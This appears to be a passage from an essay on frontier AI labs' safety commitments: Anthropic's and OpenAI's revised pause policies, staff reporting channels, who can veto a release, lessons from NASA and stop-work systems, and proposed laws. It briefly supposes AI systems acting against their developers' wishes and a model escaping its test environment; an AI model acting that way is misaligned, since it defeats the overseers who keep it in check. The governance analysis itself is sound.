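Anthropic has now committed to pausing when it is well ahead or when its rivals are careful, which is when it has the least competitive reason to continue. It has made no firm commitment to pause when a rival is both close and careless. It also acknowledged that it often wouldn't have enough information to tell which case applied.

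The company argued that catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. If a careful lab stopped while others continued, it said, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful lab could no longer do useful safety research. Semafor reported that one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and that a board member preferred flexible responses to being bound by commitments made in advance.

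Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believed it had broken its commitments, and that some now thought no lab's safety promises were worth anything. Defenders replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if rivals did not make similar commitments. This answers the charge that Anthropic broke its own rules, but it is a weaker answer to people whom Anthropic staff had told to treat the policy as binding.

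By the test used for other reversals, this one looks more like a retreat than a correction. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, a lone pause that made the world less safe, had not yet arisen. The company had also considered and rejected a version of the argument about rivals in 2023. It had learned that other labs and governments would not adopt matching rules as soon as it had hoped, but that concerned competition, not the danger of its own models. Still, a lone pause could do more harm than good, and openly withdrawing a promise is more honest than keeping it until it matters and then breaking it.

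Some of the softer commitments that replaced the pause may work. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls public goals rather than hard commitments, and grades its own progress. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic finished an automated system in October, almost three months early, for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons. However, Anthropic had set the goal itself and had been moderately confident of reaching it.

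In November 2026 Anthropic determined that it had met its threshold for AI-assisted research, which concerns a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quoted the company's explanation that it based this decision on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The company had revised the threshold's definition in April and again in July, and the changelog gives reasons for both revisions, so outsiders can at least check whether the threshold itself changed.

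On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Anthropic had dropped its general promise to pause nine months earlier. A lab that pauses without having promised to can also end the pause without breaking its word.

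### OpenAI's framework

OpenAI adopted its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The framework limited development and release according to a model's risk level, as AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* summarises. Fortune reported that OpenAI had said it would not release any model above "medium" risk, but relaxed this limit in April 2025. Under the new policy, it could release a "high risk" model after taking suitable precautions, and would consider releasing even a "critical" one if a rival had already released a similar model.

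The change to the "medium" limit was smaller than it sounds because the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards. OpenAI could already have released a very capable model if its protections were good enough. The clause on rivals was a bigger change, because another company's conduct could now lower OpenAI's requirements.

To guard against abuse of this argument, OpenAI relies mainly on having to admit the change in public, which works only if customers and staff care. Anthropic has to get approval from people outside management, and this works only if those people are independent.

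OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) argued that safety would increasingly depend on real-world safeguards as models improved, and that the update set stronger requirements for them. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows labs' safety policies, wrote that the new structure was more sensible and dealt better with AI systems acting against their developers' wishes. But he thought the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because the sections on safeguards did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that they worked.

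On 7 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the framework's highest risk level. Eleven days later, OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the framework to bring together safeguards on training and deployment. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the whole framework, but the company had described an approach that would build on the current framework and extend beyond it.

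The changes OpenAI described in August added safeguards, and its pause showed that it was willing to accept some of the burden they imposed, although it looks suspicious when a company rewrites a rule just as the rule begins to restrict it. In November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview of its safeguards from research to release, under a different title from the framework. When the new framework appears, readers can check it against the old text to see whether a critical model still requires a halt until safeguards are in place, and what happens if a rival releases one first.

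Only some of these promises have legal force. OpenAI (2026) left the practices that go beyond the law in its Preparedness Framework, outside the Frontier Governance Framework it wrote for regulators. Anthropic also uses separate documents for legal compliance. California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, so this separation makes sense, but the risk of a fine gives lawyers a reason to keep the most ambitious promises out of the enforceable document. The fine is small in any case. The maximum for a violation is $1 million, which equals the cost of a six-hour pause at the earlier example's rate of $4 million a day.

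### Whether staff can report a broken promise

Employees are often the first to know that a lab has broken a promise, so others are more likely to find out if employees are free to speak up. In their December 2025 assessment of twelve safety frameworks, Stelling and colleagues counted speak-up culture as one part of risk governance. The median company scored 20% for governance overall. That score also covers audit, board oversight and transparency, so a low figure doesn't by itself show that staff are afraid to speak up. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero.

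Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, though the study predates the company's 2026 rewrite. Under the July policy, staff can report a suspected breach anonymously and choose between at least two recipients, one of them an executive who does not report to the officer in charge of the policy. Anthropic promises to protect those who report from retaliation and to give the board quarterly updates on the reports. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns.

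Anthropic must share each full risk report, its regular account of how dangerous its models are, with at least 200 employees. If the public version leaves out something important, many people will know, and each will know that others do. Until July, the policy required Anthropic to share the full report with all staff who had regular clearance. Its reason for narrowing this, that some details had become too sensitive, is plausible, but a smaller group is also easier to pressure.

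### Who can stop a lab

The other way to protect a decision is to give someone a veto. A veto offers little protection if its holder gets their job, money or information from the people it restrains.

| Who holds the power | Who appoints and can remove them | Who pays | What they can see | Have they stopped anything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's leadership | OpenAI | Test reports and safeguards | No public case, and the group can only recommend |
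| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The OpenAI Foundation's board | OpenAI funds its work | Any report it demands | The chair would not say |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees choose their successors, but a large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust | Trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic | Risk reports and regular briefings | No public case |
| Outside evaluators | The lab invites them and can end their access | Varies; METR takes no payment from labs for evaluations | What the lab agrees to show, in some cases nearly as much as staff see | They have no veto, but labs have fixed flaws they found |
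| A government | Voters or their representatives | Taxpayers | What the law requires labs to disclose | Italy suspended ChatGPT in 2023, over privacy |

**Internal safety groups** see problems first and understand them best, but they work for the people they may have to stop. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has more formal power than OpenAI's advisory group, because the officer approves risk reports jointly with the chief executive, but the officer is still an employee. An internal group is good at stopping one dangerous run for a day, but much less able to delay a launch for months against the chief executive's wishes.

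**A board committee** has more authority, but outsiders may never learn whether it uses that authority. Zico Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that OpenAI's committee could ask the company to delay a release until certain safeguards were in place. He declined to say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. A year after the fact, the committee could publish how many releases it had delayed and for how long, without revealing anything about the models.

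Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to choose a growing share of the company's directors, eventually a majority. Under the 2026 policy, the Trust approves the company's choice of external reviewers and can demand an external review. In ordinary cases, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to go ahead and then inform the Trust. But if the case for going ahead rests heavily on the risks that rivals are already creating, the Trust and the board must both approve the risk report. This gives the Trust a veto over an argument that competitive pressure makes tempting, though the policy does not specify who decides whether a case relies heavily on it.

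**Outside evaluators** depend less on the lab for their careers. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving some of them employee-like access, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reported that they had begun work. Anthropic's policy bars reviewing organisations from having a financial interest in the company. The reviewers see nearly everything in a risk report and may publish their disagreements. But Anthropic sends them the report within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, and asks for comments within 30 days, so their criticism may arrive after the decision. The company says it will try to have the review finished before the board and the Trust see the report, and may later require this.

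Evaluators also rely on help from employees, who may be more guarded since OpenAI dismissed its technical contact for METR. A contract could reassure employees by listing the subjects they may discuss freely, and could require the lab to tell the evaluator before replacing a contact.

Governments can force an unwilling company to stop. On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. It restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy information and age checks. OpenAI could not dismiss the regulator or cut its pay. But the regulator acted after the release, on a question it understood well, and could judge the fixes from outside the company. An official would find it harder to judge whether a model still in training might escape its test environment. The European Commission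 has had the power since August 2026 to order companies to restrict or withdraw general-purpose models, so it will need people who can make that judgement.

### NASA's independent engineers

NASA tried to create an independent check after it lost a second space shuttle. During Columbia's launch on 16 January 2003, a piece of foam struck its left wing. Engineers asked for pictures of the damage, but managers did not pursue the request. The shuttle broke apart on re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven people on board. The accident board found that engineers had to prove that the situation was unsafe, as they had before Challenger.

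The board recommended an independent technical authority that would own the shuttle's technical requirements and approve every exception to them. NASA's headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA introduced a version in 2005 and reorganised it the next year to run through the chief engineers at its research and flight centres. These engineers remained outside the project's chain of command but were less separate from it than the board had proposed.

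The new arrangement was tested in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers had redesigned some foam on the fuel tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He argued that the foam threatened the shuttle more than the crew, who could shelter on the space station and wait for rescue. He also thought a delay would create more schedule pressure later. Scolese and O'Connor recorded their objections but did not appeal, and Discovery flew safely in July.

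The safe landing does not show that Griffin was right. But the objections reached him as the person making the decision, and he had to answer them in public under his own name. In 1986 NASA's top officials had never heard the engineers' objections. In February 2009, after an all-day review, managers sided with the doubters and postponed another flight because engineers could not yet explain the danger from a broken fuel valve. The shuttle flew in March, after more tests.

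A lab could copy this without giving its engineers an absolute veto. The head of testing would report to someone with no launch target, and the chief executive could overrule an objection only in writing, with a copy to the board.

### Workers who can stop the job

Some industries let any worker stop work. At Toyota's factories, a worker who sees a problem pulls a cord that calls a team leader, and the line stops if they can't fix the problem in time. In a 1992 Harvard case study of Toyota's Kentucky plant, Kazuhiro Mishina reported that a worker pulled the cord nearly a dozen times per shift on average, and that about one of those pulls stopped the line. Most pulls concern the quality of the car, not danger. Workers use the cord so often because each pull causes little disruption and help comes within seconds.

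Everyone on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig also had the authority to stop unsafe work, but nobody used it in time to prevent the explosion of 20 April 2010, which killed 11 people. In a survey of the rig owner's crews a few weeks earlier, about 46% had said that some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. Another obstacle was that the crew had misread a crucial pressure test and so hadn't recognised the danger.

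Even when workers see a hazard, they often don't step in. In a 2010 survey by the consulting firm RAD Group, about 2,600 employees said they stepped in about 39% of the time when they saw something unsafe. The figure is only a rough guide, because the firm sells training in how to speak up and people may misremember how often they stepped in.

Sweden gives stop-work authority a firmer legal basis. A safety representative chosen by the workers or their union can halt a job that poses an immediate and serious danger if the employer won't act. The stop lasts until a government inspector rules on it, and the representative is not liable for the cost. Sweden has roughly 100,000 such representatives, but inspectors hear of only about a hundred stops in an ordinary year. The number may be low because employers fix most problems as soon as a representative mentions the power, or because representatives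 are still afraid to use it. Jop Havinga and colleagues, who studied stop-work decisions in 2021, found that workers often adjust how they do a job without formally stopping it, and a count of stops would miss those adjustments.

These cases suggest that a lab should make the first stop short and easy, and have someone outside the project review it quickly. Suppose any tester can halt a training run for six hours, at a cost of $1 million each time, and testers do so 40 times a year. The $40 million is worth spending if the stops together cut the yearly chance of a $5 billion accident by more than

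$40 million ÷ $5 billion = 0.8 percentage points

The lab should count the stops and publish the total internally. If nobody has used the power for a year, managers should find out whether staff had no reason to use it or doubted that they could.

### Rules that bind every lab

Anthropic said it changed its policy because a lab that stops alone may lose to one that doesn't, and none of these arrangements solves that problem. On 30 November 2026, leaders of several frontier labs asked for rules that would apply to all of them. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all called for strict limits on the same day.

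In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that labs had to improve their models more slowly. In November he proposed a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside each lab and a "speed limit" on using AI to improve AI. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), labs would have to wait 60 to 90 days before a new model could help develop the next one, and the government might be able to block training or releases.

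Meanwhile, Parekh (2026) reported in *AI* that Anthropic had adopted its own 14-day wait and delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days shows how much competition can matter. Suppose a lab is 60 days ahead of its nearest rival. If it alone waits 14 days, it is still 46 days ahead, but if it alone waits 75 days, it falls 15 days behind. If the law makes both labs wait 75 days, it keeps its 60-day lead.

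Parekh noted that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading after it announced these steps. The shares had dipped below their launch price the week before, and one morning's trading proves little, but the rise gives some reason to doubt that investors will always punish caution.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a limit on ability instead of a waiting period. The Next Web reported in November that they wanted labs to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise the limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. They suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected in December that this measure misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. A waiting period is easier to check, but it applies equally to small and large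 improvements.

None of the three major AI proposals before Congress had become law by early December. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reported that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, still a draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. A law like this would remove a lab's fear of losing to American rivals but not to Chinese ones.

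Amodei opposes a general pause partly for that reason. He thinks stopping is infeasible and would risk letting authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and he believes labs can build it safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserted this optimism without arguing for it. Anthropic had earlier suggested a global mechanism for slowing down, which would require the leading labs to take part and to have a credible way to prove they had slowed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think the call was genuine and that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. Anthropic's later delays are some evidence against that, though they were short and the company set their length itself.

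Critics on both the right and the left fear regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the term for Amodei's plan. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thought Trump was foolish to reject regulation but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. A waiting period could preserve the current leaders' advantage, as the example of the 60-day lead shows. The critics' case is stronger if a bill puts heavy costs on small companies or lets the labs choose their own evaluators. It is weaker if the bill applies only to the most capable models and lets officials block them in a way the labs can't easily delay.

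A voluntary agreement between labs would avoid some of that risk but create an antitrust risk, because the law forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce, even with good motives. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) opens by quoting an accusation that the labs want to suspend the law "so you can form a cartel". The Associated Press reported in September that chatbot subscribers had sued four AI companies, alleging that the company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

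Labs can reduce the legal risk by sharing test methods and incident reports but not release dates or prices. A law that ordered each company to wait would require no agreement between them. But Congress would then have to write the limits itself, and much of the technical knowledge it would need is inside the companies.
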